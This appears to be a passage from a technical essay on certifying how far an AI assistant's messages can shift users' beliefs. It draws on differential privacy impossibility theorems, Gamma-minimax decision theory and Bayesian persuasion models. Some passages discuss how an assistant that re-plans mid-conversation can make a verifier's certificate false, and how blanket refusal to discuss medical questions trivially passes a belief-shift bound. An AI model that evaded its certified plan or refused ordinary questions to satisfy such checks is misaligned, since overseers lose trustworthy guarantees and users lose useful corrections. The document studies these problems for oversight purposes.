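Sørensen and colleagues say that the strict privacy guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. Their own bounds let the guarantee fail with a small probability, but this hardly helps with a yes-or-no question. If the assistant could tell the plain truth in 1% of conversations and had to respect the cap in the rest, its accuracy would rise from 59.9% to 60.3%.

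### What a narrower set buys

The verifier can allow much more informative messages by ruling out some priors. Suppose every receiver gives the supplement at most a 5% chance of working. The receiver who could shift furthest upwards starts at 5% (odds of 1/19) and may go no higher than 15% (odds of 3/17), so a message may multiply the odds by up to 57/17, or about 3.35. Downward shifts need no cap, because nobody in this set can fall by more than five points.

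*Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019) works out the best policy for two states when the caps differ by direction. In one of its examples, a survey about drug use, only people who have used drugs need protection. They always answer "yes", and people who haven't used drugs sometimes answer "yes" too, so a "yes" is only weak evidence of drug use. Under the same kind of policy, the assistant in the supplement example says "try it" whenever the supplement works and 30% of the time when it doesn't.

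The table applies the same reasoning to other sets, still with a limit of ten points.

| Highest prior in Γ | Largest rise in the odds | Says "try it" if the supplement works | Says "don't bother" if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 12.2 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3.35 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 2.25 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.20 | 1.71 | 75% | 56% |
| No limit | 1.49 | 60% | 60% |

Excluding the middle of the range helps most, because a given message shifts people's beliefs furthest there. By contrast, for limits on the ratio of posterior to prior, Grosse and colleagues found that knowing the distribution helped less as it became more lopsided.

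The gain in accuracy comes with large belief changes for anyone whose prior the verifier wrongly excluded. Under the policy for priors up to 5%, a receiver who starts at 40% and hears "try it" moves to 69%. One who starts at 90% and hears "don't bother" falls to zero, because the assistant never says that about a supplement that works.

### Dwork and Naor's impossibility result

Privacy researchers ran into the conflict between usefulness and protection much earlier. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can achieve this.

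1. The release is useful. It answers a list of questions whose answers nobody could reliably guess beforehand.
2. The database contains a secret, which is some fact whose exposure would count as a breach of privacy.
3. The release alone doesn't expose the secret.
4. Observers may have side knowledge, and this can be any information about the database.

It follows that some piece of side knowledge is useless alone but exposes the secret when somebody combines it with the release. In their illustration, exact heights are secret and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who already knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then work out her height, even if she is not in the database.

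The proof is easiest to follow with one yes-or-no answer and one yes-or-no secret. Suppose the observer's side knowledge is whether the two match. If the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, this side knowledge alone reveals nothing about the secret. Once the release supplies the answer, the observer can work out the secret. For a longer secret, Dwork and Naor extract a random string from the published answers and use it as a key to encrypt the secret. The side knowledge is the encrypted secret, and the release gives the observer the key. This requires the answers to be much harder to guess than a random string as long as the secret. For a 10-bit secret, even the most likely list of answers must have a probability below about one in a billion.

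Adding noise to the release isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. A second version covers releases that get a limited share of the answers wrong, because the side knowledge can include an error-correcting code.

The magazine example from the discussion of dilation has the same structure, with a remembered review as the side knowledge. A cap between every pair of states blocks the attack, but only by violating the first premise. Under a cap of 1.49, a message can multiply a receiver's chance of guessing the answers by at most 1.49, so a receiver who had almost no chance beforehand still has almost none.

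### The no-free-lunch theorem

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a different result in 2011, which has three premises. Machanavajjhala (2012) restates it in lecture form in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*.

1. The release has at least a sliver of usefulness. There are some k databases that its output almost always tells apart. Distinguishing a table with fewer than 100 entries from one with more than a billion would count, with k equal to 2.
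2. Some sensitive question has k possible answers.
3. The data could come from any probability distribution.

Under at least one of those distributions, every answer to the sensitive question is equally likely before the release, but an observer who sees the release can almost always identify the correct one. Suppose a hospital publishes roughly how many of its patients have cancer, and an observer believes that either all of them have it or none do. This observer can tell from even a very noisy count whether any particular patient has cancer.

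To protect patients from every such observer, the hospital must make each output about equally likely whether everyone has cancer or nobody does. Machanavajjhala points out that the noise must then grow in proportion to the size of the database. With 10,000 patients, a cap of 1.49 and the standard kind of noise, ordinary differential privacy produces an average error of about 2.5 patients. Applying the same cap between every pair of databases raises the average error to about 25,000, more than the number of patients.

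Saeidian and colleagues stress that the two theorems have different causes. Dwork and Naor's theorem holds even if everybody knows the true distribution, because the problem comes from side knowledge. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's no-free-lunch theorem depends on allowing every distribution, so a verifier can get around it by narrowing Γ, as in the table above. But agreement about whether the supplement works would not get around Dwork and Naor's theorem unless the verifier could also limit what else receivers know.

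### What carries over to persuasion

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to persuasion almost unchanged, although none of this work is about persuasion. The mathematics is the same whether the state of the world is a hospital's records or the effect of a supplement. If an assistant can reliably tell two states apart, there is a prior under which its answer greatly changes a person's beliefs.

Dwork and Naor's explanation of their result also applies to AI assistants. Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended reader has the key. A key can't protect a database this way, because the analyst it should inform is also the adversary. Likewise, the person an assistant should inform is the person whose beliefs the verifier wants to protect.

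The theorems' idea of harm doesn't carry over to AI assistants. In both theorems, the bad outcome is that an observer guesses something correctly, but someone asking about a supplement usually wants to reach the correct answer. The theorems show that a useful assistant must be able to change somebody's beliefs a lot, but not that it will mislead anyone.

False side knowledge is the more worrying case for persuasion. Someone who is wrong about how Terry Gross's height compares with the average Lithuanian woman's will become confident of the wrong height for Gross after reading an accurate table. The attackers in the two theorems have correct information, so neither theorem covers this person. A shift bound has the advantage of covering this case.

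Differential privacy, the solution that privacy researchers adopted, isn't available here either. It replaces Dalenius's goal with a limit on the effect of one person's record, but someone asking an assistant for advice has no record to withhold. The natural equivalent is to limit the difference between their beliefs with and without the message, which is the shift bound again.

### Protecting some facts and releasing others

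Saeidian and colleagues argue that the impossibility results are less damaging than they look, because not every fact needs protection. They divide the features of a dataset by how predictable they are to someone who knows the true distribution. Predictable features describe the population as a whole, and publishing them makes a release useful. Unpredictable features are specific to the dataset and should stay hidden. For example, Saeidian and colleagues don't count it as a breach of Bob's privacy if an insurer learns the rate of lung disease among smokers and raises his premium, because anybody who knew the population could have drawn the same conclusion about him.

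Their main theorem applies to any policy whose pointwise maximal leakage, the measure of belief change described earlier, is at most ε under the true distribution. No message from such a policy reveals with certainty any feature whose min-entropy is above ε. (Min-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the most likely value, so it is high when even the best guess is unlikely to be right.) This holds for every observer whose prior gives each state positive probability, because a message that makes one such observer certain of a feature makes all of them certain of it.

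Observers with mistaken beliefs may learn a great deal from the predictable features. Saeidian and colleagues say this is not a concern, since the observers can't infer anything specific to the dataset. The same seems true of persuasion. An assistant could say outright that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the verifier wouldn't count the statement as a violation if it surprised someone.

The theorem is much weaker than a shift bound because it only rules out certainty. Suppose the supplement is equally likely to work or not, and the assistant is right 75% of the time. The theorem applies and nobody becomes certain, but a receiver who starts at 37% can still shift by 27 points. The approach also needs a true distribution, which for a database describes the population the records come from. For a single supplement, the verifier would have to decide how predictable the answer is, which comes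 close to deciding whether the supplement works.

Acharya and colleagues offer a version that requires less knowledge. Their method groups the states into blocks and applies the cap only within each block. A phone user, for instance, might be willing to reveal their city but not their location within it. When the blocks are about the same size, the number of users needed to estimate where people go falls by a factor equal to the number of blocks. A verifier could similarly let an assistant speak freely about whether a type of treatment works, but cap what it implies about which brand is best. Somebody still has to choose the blocks, but they don't need to know the answers or anyone's prior.

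### Correcting a confident error

A more basic objection to shift bounds is that true evidence ought to change people's minds. Suppose someone is 95% sure that antibiotics cure colds. Under a limit of ten points, even a verifier who knew this person's prior couldn't let the assistant bring them below 85%. A verifier who doesn't know it must use the cap of 1.49, which brings them down only to 92.7%. Someone who is 99% sure would fall by half a point. The cap has to be set for people near even odds, because they are the easiest to shift, so it allows the least correction for those who are most confidently wrong.

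Silence, on the other hand, satisfies the bound perfectly. Dwork and Naor observe that a database which always outputs nothing protects privacy completely, and for this reason their theorem has to assume some usefulness. In the same way, an assistant that answers every medical question with "I can't discuss that" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and passes with a δ of zero. The person goes on taking antibiotics for colds. (An assistant that falls silent only when the truth is inconvenient doesn't pass so easily, because its silence is then a message to anyone who knows its policy.)

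A reasonable defence of the bound is that the verifier often can't tell a correction from a deception. The rule that stops an assistant from talking someone out of a confident error also stops it from talking someone else out of a confident truth. That protection may be worth the lost information on a disputed question, but on a settled one the verifier gives up a lot of useful correction to guard against a deception it could have recognised.

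### Measuring from the full evidence instead

An alternative is to change the starting point of the measurement. Instead of limiting how far a message moves someone from their prior, the verifier could limit how far it leaves them from the belief they would hold if they had seen all the evidence. No published standard appears to define such a bound, but its main properties follow from Bayes' rule. Let E be all the evidence the assistant has. For every prior π in Γ, and for every message m that the assistant might send when its evidence is E, the bound requires

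|π(H | m) − π(H | E)| ≤ δ

A limit on the gap between a person's final belief and the belief they would hold after seeing all the evidence requires the assistant to correct errors. Suppose a person is 95% sure that antibiotics cure colds, and the evidence against this is strong enough to divide the odds by 1,000. Seeing all of it would lower their belief to about 2%. An assistant that stays silent leaves them 93 points above that and so violates the limit.

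However, the belief the receiver should reach now depends on their prior, so the verifier can't write down one correct belief for everybody. After the same evidence, someone who started at 50% would end at 0.1%, and someone who started at 99.9% would end at 50%.

This problem is avoidable when there are only two states. Both beliefs start from the same prior odds, so dividing one set of posterior odds by the other cancels the prior and leaves the message's likelihood ratio divided by the evidence's. By the earlier derivation, the gap is at most ten points for every prior if the message's likelihood ratio is within a factor of 1.49 of the evidence's. An ordinary shift bound is the special case in which the evidence has a ratio of 1, so using it for every question assumes there is never any evidence to report.

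A tight shift bound also favours an assistant that gives a noisy yes or no, while the full-evidence bound favours one that gives detailed answers. This is because a message that covers both strong and weak evidence will leave the receiver too far from the full-evidence belief in one of the two cases. If the evidence could multiply the odds by anything from 1/1,000 to 1,000, a scale of 35 grades would guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points between the receiver's belief and the belief all the evidence would produce. Giving the receiver all the evidence leaves no gap, whatever their prior.

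With more than two states, the prior doesn't cancel. Suppose a trial of the migraine supplement finds a small improvement, a result with probability 0.1 if the supplement is useless, 0.6 if it helps mildly and 0.05 if it helps strongly. Two receivers both think there is a 50% chance that the supplement works, but one thinks any effect would be mild and the other thinks it would be strong. Seeing the trial raises the first receiver's probability to 86% and lowers the second's to 33%. A verifier who doesn't know their priors can't tell whether an assistant's summary of the trial should make a receiver more or less confident, and only reporting the result itself is right for both.

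The bound also requires the verifier to inspect both the policy and the evidence, and gaps in that evidence weaken the guarantee. A company that avoids running trials it expects to fail could disclose all its results and meet the bound exactly, even if the missing trials would have led receivers to a different belief.

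## Choosing a messaging policy by its worst prior

The bounds so far give the most that a fixed AI policy could shift someone's beliefs. A developer also has to choose which policy to build, and a limit on belief change isn't enough to make that choice, because many policies may satisfy the same limit and a policy of staying silent satisfies every such limit.

We certify a policy by finding its worst result over the priors in Γ. To choose among several policies, we find this result for each and pick the policy whose worst result is least bad. Statisticians call this rule Gamma-minimax. Herbert Robbins proposed it in 1951. The tutorial *Γ-Minimax* places it between the Bayesian approach and the minimax approach, which guards against the worst case without using a prior. Economists apply the same rule to senders who want to persuade, as the next section describes.

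In a certificate, each prior in Γ belongs to a receiver. Here, a developer is choosing one policy for many people, so each prior instead describes those people, for example how many of them hold a certain background belief. Γ contains every mix of users that the developer can't rule out.

### One message and an unknown audience

Suppose the migraine assistant could add that the supplement has few side effects. This is true and helps most users decide, but some users believe that anything with few side effects is safe to combine with other medicines, so the message misleads them. Each user the message helps counts as +1, each user it misleads as −2, and each user who doesn't receive it as 0. The developer knows only that the share of users with the mistaken belief, s, is between 0.2 and 0.4.

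If the assistant always sends the message, the average score is

1 × (1 − s) − 2 × s = 1 − 3s

The average score is 0.4 when s is 0.2, zero when s is a third, and −0.2 when s is 0.4. A Bayesian developer who was sure that s was 0.3 would send the message, for an average score of 0.1. A developer who couldn't rule out any value of s would withhold it, because sending it scores −2 if everyone in the audience has the mistaken belief. These are the two extreme cases of Gamma-minimax, in which Γ contains either a single prior or every prior.

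Under **gamma-minimax loss**, the developer chooses the policy with the best worst-case score, where a loss is a score with the sign reversed. Sending the message can score as low as −0.2 and withholding it always scores 0, so the developer withholds it. Sending it to only some users doesn't help, because the worst-case score is still below 0.

**Gamma-minimax regret** compares each policy with the best policy for the same share of users. If s is 0.2, sending is best and withholding does 0.4 worse. If s is 0.4, withholding is best and sending does 0.2 worse.

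| Policy | Regret if s is 0.2 | Regret if s is 0.4 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never send | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always send | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Send two times in three | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Judged by regret, sending is therefore better than withholding, and sending two times in three is best, because it makes the regret equal at the two ends of the range. Shares between those ends give less regret.

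The best policy depends on what it is compared with, though. An all-knowing chooser, who can see each user's beliefs, would send the message only to those it helps and would score 1 − s. Compared with this chooser, always sending has a regret of 2s and never sending has a regret of 1 − s. Both have a worst-case regret of 0.8, and the best policy is to send one time in three, which lowers it to 0.67. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) defines regret against a chooser who knows the true state, so the developer has to decide whether "the state" means the make-up of the audience or the beliefs of each user. The make-up of the audience seems fairer for an assistant that can't see what users believe, since no policy open to it could match the all-knowing chooser.

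### A game against Nature

Statisticians often solve these problems by imagining a game in which the developer picks a policy and an opponent called Nature picks a prior from Γ to make the result as bad as possible. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice is called a **least favourable prior**, and the developer's policy is optimal for an ordinary Bayesian with that prior.

In the regret example (with the audience as the state), Nature picks a share of 0.2 with probability one third and a share of 0.4 with probability two thirds. The average share is then a third, at which sending and withholding score the same. A Bayesian with this prior would therefore be indifferent between sending two times in three and sending at any other frequency. But two in three is the only frequency that Nature can't exploit. If the assistant sent more often, Nature would always pick 0.4, and if it sent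 less often, Nature would always pick 0.2.

A least favourable prior can be one that nobody believes. In *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022) recover a signal from noisy data. Their set of priors, Γ, contains every prior that gives a fixed probability to a component of the signal being exactly zero and distributes the rest symmetrically between −m and m. When m is small enough, the least favourable prior splits the remaining probability equally between −m and m. Nobody would expect every component of a signal to be either absent or at full strength, but the best estimate under that prior has the smallest worst-case error across Γ.

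### When the best plan stops being best

A Bayesian with one prior who plans for every possible observation will still agree with the plan after making the observation, but someone who chooses by the worst prior in a set may not. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows this with coloured balls in an urn, and the same numbers apply to an example with users of an assistant.

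Suppose exactly a third of the users take drug A. The rest take either drug B or no medicine, and the developer knows only that between a sixth and a half of all users take drug B. The assistant has two leaflets about the supplement. Leaflet A is right for people who take drug A or no medicine, and leaflet B is right for people who take drug B or no medicine.

Leaflet B is right for exactly two thirds of users, however many of them take drug B. Leaflet A might be right for only half. A developer who judges each leaflet by its worst case therefore plans to give everyone leaflet B.

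Now the assistant asks a user whether they take any medicine, and the user says yes. Among users who say yes, at least 40% take drug A, but as few as a third could be taking drug B, so leaflet A now has the better worst case. If the user had said no, both leaflets would have been right. Leaflet A is therefore at least as good after either reply, even though leaflet B was better before the question, a reversal called **dynamic inconsistency**.

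It happens because the plan's risks offset each other. If few users take drug B, then many take nothing, and leaflet B is right for them too. Once a user says yes, the people who take nothing are ruled out, so they no longer offset the risk that few users take drug B.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains such reversals as a confusion between two games against a bookie. Giving everyone leaflet B is best if the bookie has to choose a prior before the user replies, but leaflet A is best if the bookie can wait for the reply. The paper concludes that people should work out which bookie they need protection from. The number of users who take drug B doesn't change when one of them answers a question, so a bookie who chooses beforehand seems the better model of a population. The drawback is that a user who says yes gets a leaflet chosen partly for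 the sake of people who would have said no.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider found the condition that rules out these reversals. Take any three priors m, p and p′ from the set. Use m for the probability of each reply, p for beliefs after "yes" and p′ for beliefs after "no", and combine them:

m(yes) × p(· | yes) + m(no) × p′(· | no)

The set is **rectangular** if it contains every such combination. Given some standard assumptions about preferences, Epstein and Schneider proved that someone who judges options by their worst case at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if their set is rectangular and they update it prior by prior.

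The leaflet set isn't rectangular. Under one prior in the set, half of all users take drug B, so five sixths say yes. Under another, only a sixth take drug B, so two thirds of those who say yes take drug A. Combining the first prior's probability of a yes with the second's probability of drug A given a yes implies that 56% of all users take drug A, but the developer knows that exactly a third do.

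Any set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations. Here, the enlarged set includes priors under which anywhere from 20% to 56% of users take drug A. Leaflet B's worst case then falls from 67% to 44%, while leaflet A's stays at 50%. Leaflet A is now best both before and after the question, but the developer gets this consistency by ignoring something it knows. Epstein and Schneider accept that their remedy reverses a sensible choice here, and say that dynamic consistency may be "problematic" in some settings. They find it more natural when people form their beliefs one step at a time, as in a model of how a price will move tomorrow given its level today.

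Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the assistant had asked "do you take drug A?", the original set would already have been rectangular. A developer would therefore need a different Γ for each order of questions, which is awkward for a chatbot because its users decide the direction of the conversation.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives a similar warning about waiting for the data and then choosing by the worst case. In one example, a policy is equally likely to help or harm people. The harm could average anywhere from 1 to 3 units, and the benefit is assumed to average the same amount, so the expected effect is zero under every prior in the set. A study then reports, with 90% accuracy, whether the policy helps. If the study reports harm, the worst prior is the one with effects of 3, which gives an expected effect of −2.4. If it reports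 benefit, the worst prior is the one with effects of 1, which gives +0.8. These two worst cases average −0.8 instead of zero. Choosing by the worst case after the data arrive allows a different prior for each report, which amounts to adding priors that the decision-maker had ruled out.

Lim considers sets in which every prior makes the same prediction about the data. For such a set, choosing after seeing the data adds no new priors if and only if all its priors agree on the probabilities of whatever the data can reveal and the remaining uncertainty is separate for each case, with no link like the one between harm and benefit above. Lim argues that people should use the worst case after seeing the data only when their set meets both conditions.

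### Lim and Park's test and remedy

Lim and Park use least favourable priors to test whether a plan is still believable after the data arrive. A minimax-regret plan is the best response to a least favourable prior, so following the plan means acting as if one held that prior and had updated it on the data. If the updated prior is absurd, people will probably want to abandon the plan.

Their main example is a rule for choosing between two treatments, which Stoye derived in 2009 for trials that assign patients by a fair coin. The rule adds the successes under the new treatment to the failures under the old one, and recommends the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Suppose 99 of 100 patients recover with the new treatment and 550 of 1,000 with the old one. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, just under half of the 1,100 patients, so the rule recommends the old treatment.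 Every least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, but the observed difference is 44 points.

This case is extreme, since a fair coin would practically never split patients 100 to 1,000, but Lim and Park also found disagreements in a real experiment on messaging. Bursztyn and colleagues had told a random half of 500 Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home, which most of the men underestimated. This raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23.5% to 32%. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who got the information signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who didn't get it. A conventional one-sided test favours giving such men the information (p = 0.041). Under Stoye's rule, they wouldn't get it, because the 7 informed men who signed up and the 15 uninformed men who didn't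 add up to 22, one short of half the subgroup.

Lim and Park found 18 subgroups like this, but only two passed the test at the 5% level. The subgroups overlap and come from combinations of up to three of the men's characteristics, so a search this wide was likely to find some disagreements.

Their remedy changes where the worst case enters the calculation. Gamma-minimax averages a policy's results over everything that might happen and then takes the worst prior. Lim and Park take the worst case separately after each observation z and then average, so the policy maximises

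the average over z of [the smallest expected score, over all beliefs in Q(z), of what the policy does after z]

Here Q(z) is the set of beliefs that the decision-maker expects to use after seeing z. It can come from updating each prior, or it can be an ordinary confidence interval. Nature now moves after the observation, so the best plan is to do what will look best after each observation, and the decision-maker has no reason to depart from it. In the Saudi experiment, the matching rule for regret, used with confidence intervals, is to give the information whenever the estimated effect is positive.

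Averaging over z requires a single probability distribution for the observations, which may be hard to defend. In the leaflet example, anywhere from half to five sixths of users might say yes. But if the policy can respond differently to each observation, the distribution doesn't affect which response is best.

The bigger drawback of Lim and Park's approach, which gives leaflet A to users who say yes, is that it weakens the original guarantee. Before the conversation, the developer can promise the right leaflet to only half of all users, instead of the two thirds it could promise under the leaflet B plan.

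The opposite solution is to make the AI stick to its plan. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built simple agents that choose by the worst case. When an observation rules out a branch of the future, the agent keeps the expected reward from that branch as a fixed bonus attached to each prior.

In the leaflet example, the agent therefore still counts the users who would have said no, even after a "yes". Leaflet B's score stays at two thirds and leaflet A's worst case at a half, so the agent still hands out leaflet B. Such agents had lower worst-case regret than conventional ones in a test with this kind of uncertainty, but so far they handle only small problems in which the situation doesn't change from one choice to the next.

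### Certificates issued before a conversation

Dynamic inconsistency affects guarantees about averages, such as "at least two thirds of users will get the right leaflet". It doesn't affect the shift bound, because the largest change is the same whether the verifier searches through the priors first or the messages first.

Suppose a verifier certifies that guarantee because the developer's best plan achieves it. If the assistant reconsiders after each reply, it will switch to leaflet A for users who say yes, and the true guarantee is only a half. The certificate is then false, even though the assistant's reasoning is sound and the developer's estimates were right.

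The verifier therefore has to know whether the AI will follow a fixed plan or choose again during the conversation. If it will choose again, the verifier can work backwards from the last reply to find what the AI would do at each point, and certify that policy instead. This is probably safer than relying on a promise to stick to the plan, at least for an AI that can see when the plan looks bad for the person it is talking to. Shift bounds also hold only for the policy the AI actually follows.

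### Letting the least plausible prior decide

An obvious complaint about Gamma-minimax is that the decision depends on the most extreme prior in the set, even if that prior is also the least plausible. In the side-effects example, sending the message does good if the share is below a third, which covers two thirds of the range. The developer still withholds the message because the share might be 0.4.

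Using regret helps because it counts the good that a cautious policy fails to do. But extreme priors still determine the result, since the two-in-three policy depends only on the shares 0.2 and 0.4. Regret can also produce strange recommendations, as Stoye's rule shows.

Another reply is that a developer who finds a share of 0.4 implausible should remove it from Γ. This works, but the decision is then very sensitive to where the set ends. The developer sends the message to everyone if the upper limit is 0.33, and to no one if it is 0.34. Some people would prefer a set with soft edges, in which priors count for less as they become less plausible. Grünwald and Halpern object that this amounts to having a single prior, and that hard edges are sometimes natural, for instance when an event is known to be impossible. They also point out that the worst-case choice often matches the Bayesian choice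 under a "maximum entropy" prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow and which few people would call pessimistic.

A compromise is to weigh the worst case against the average. Suppose the developer's best guess is a share of 0.25, which gives sending a score of 0.25. If this score and the worst case of −0.2 get equal weight, the combined score is 0.025, so the developer sends the message. Sending remains better until the worst case gets more than about 56% of the weight.

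This is another way of shrinking Γ. Mixing the best guess equally with every share from 0.2 to 0.4 gives a contamination class from 0.225 to 0.325, and the worst score in that class is also 0.025. The developer still has to choose a number, but may find it easier to decide how much the worst case should matter than exactly where the range of plausible shares ends.

Models that put weights on the priors can also be dynamically inconsistent. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the smooth ambiguity model, a popular example, is dynamically consistent only if it meets a condition similar to rectangularity.

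How cautious the rule seems also depends on the score for withholding the message. The example assumed that withholding it does users no harm. If it left them worse off by 0.3 on average, for example because they put up with migraines they could have prevented, even a share of 0.4 would favour sending. If a developer assumes that withholding a message is harmless, the worst-case rule will often favour withholding it.

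### Computing the policy

With two policies and one unknown share, the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic. For larger problems, Qiu and Luedtke give algorithms for sets of priors defined by the moment and quantile constraints described earlier. They designed the algorithms for statistical estimates, but a messaging policy could take the place of the estimate.

1. Replace the infinitely many possible states with a finite grid. A linear programme, like the ones used earlier for posteriors, then finds the worst prior for any given policy.
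2. Adjust the policy slightly to improve its result under that prior, find the new worst prior, and repeat.
3. Add more states to the grid and start again, until the new states barely change the worst case.

The second step uses gradient descent, which may settle on a policy that is better only than similar policies. Qiu and Luedtke instead use fictitious play, in which the developer and Nature take turns choosing the best response to the mix of the other's past choices. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the worst case of the developer's mix approaches the best possible value for the grid, even with infinitely many policies to choose from. In the side-effects example, with regret as the loss, the assistant would end up sending the message in about two thirds of the rounds.

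Adding states at random can be very slow, so Qiu and Luedtke favour states that fit the prior information and for which the current policy does badly. They warn that the process can still stop too early if the new states happen to be uninformative. An earlier algorithm by Noubiap and Seidel (2001) stops only when the worst case on the grid is close to the worst case over all of Γ, but its check requires the space of possible states to be compact, which roughly means that it has no gaps and does not extend infinitely.

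A developer can use a grid of priors from Γ to search for a good policy, as long as the verifier then bounds that policy's worst case over all of Γ. The grid may omit the worst priors in Γ, so the worst case computed on it is either correct or too optimistic, which makes it risky to certify a policy from the grid alone. If the search was poor, the certified limit is still valid, but looser than it could have been.

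## Persuasion when the sender does not know the receiver's prior

The developer in the leaflet example wanted every user to get the right leaflet. Economists who study persuasion usually start with a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's, such as a company that wants people to buy its supplement whether or not it works. If the company doesn't know what people believe, it has much the same problem as the verifier, and several economists have solved it using sets of priors. But the verifier can't use their solutions directly, because the worst prior for a sender is usually not the worst one for a receiver.

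### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard model is from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not he is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena and what tests to run, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

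Without an investigation, the judge never convicts. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The probability that it points to guilt is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

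This is possible because Bayes' rule restricts only the average of the posteriors. The judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, so the sender only has to find the best one. Here, it leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and only just persuaded of guilt when she convicts, since any stronger evidence of guilt would not help the sender.

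The figure of three in seven also follows from the 1/k limit on how often the odds of a false claim can rise by a factor of k. For a conviction, the judge's odds of guilt have to rise from 3/7 to 1, a factor of 7/3. When the defendant is innocent, this can happen at most three times in seven, and the prosecutor's investigation reaches that limit.

In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", the prosecutor's best strategy depends heavily on knowing the judge's prior. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that always reports guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent, so a report of guilt raises the judge's probability to exactly 0.5. If the judge's prior is 0.29 instead, the same report raises it only to 0.488, and the judge never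 convicts.

### When the two start with different priors

A receiver expects their own posteriors to average to their prior, but someone with a different prior may not expect the receiver's posteriors to do so. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and a receiver who agree about how the policy works but disagree about how likely each state of the world is, so they also disagree about how likely each message is.

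For example, a receiver gives the migraine supplement a 0.2 chance of working, but the developer knows that only 5% of such supplements work. The receiver expects to hear "try it" 28% of the time, and the developer expects it 22% of the time. So the developer expects the receiver's belief to fall on average from 0.2 to 0.18. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a more general result, which is roughly that each of two people with different priors expects more information to bring the other closer to their own view.

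A sender who can choose what to reveal may be able to avoid this. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7.

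The politician expects that a pilot study revealing the exact benefit would lower the bureaucrat's effort to 1.1 on average. She does better with a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His effort falls to 1.5 if it is, but otherwise rises to 1.83 because he thinks a benefit of 2 is much more likely than 1. The politician thinks there is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. The bureaucrat puts that chance at only 60% and still expects an average of 1.7.

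Alonso and Câmara proved that when there are at least three states and the receiver's action equals an expected value, a sender who cares about that action can gain from some policy for almost any pair of priors. However, the difference in priors doesn't give the sender any new ways to change beliefs. Under any policy, the receiver's posterior probability for each state is the sender's posterior probability multiplied by the ratio of the receiver's prior to the sender's for that state, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

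A verifier should therefore not assume that belief changes cancel out across a population. If many people share a mistaken prior, an AI can move their average belief in a direction none of them expects. This problem doesn't affect a shift bound.

### Kosterina's model

*Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs* (Kosterina, 2017) drops the assumption that the sender knows the receiver's prior. In its main example, a drug company wants a regulator to approve a drug no matter how unsafe it is. The drug's safety is a number ω, and the regulator approves the drug if the expected value of ω is at least a*.

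The company knows only that the regulator assigns a probability of at least β to the drug's safety being α or more, where α is above a*. Γ contains every prior that fits this. The regulator might think an unsafe drug would be slightly below standard, or terrible. Kosterina assumes that a regulator with the most pessimistic prior in Γ wouldn't approve the drug without evidence.

The order of moves is as follows.

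1. The company commits to a policy for testing and reporting.
2. Nature picks the prior in Γ that is worst for the company.
3. Chance determines the drug's safety, and the policy produces a message.
4. The regulator, who knows the policy, updates by Bayes' rule and decides.

The company is using Gamma-minimax, with its own failure to win approval as the loss. Its best policy always recommends approval if the safety is a* or more. Below a*, it recommends approval with probability

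min{β(α − a*) / ((1 − β)(a* − ω)), 1}

The formula comes from a regulator who gives probability β to a safety of exactly α and the remaining 1 − β to a single unsafe value ω. Let s be the probability that the company recommends a drug with safety ω. After a recommendation, the regulator's expected safety is

[βα + (1 − β)sω] / [β + (1 − β)s]

This is at least a* if

(1 − β)s(a* − ω) ≤ β(α − a*)

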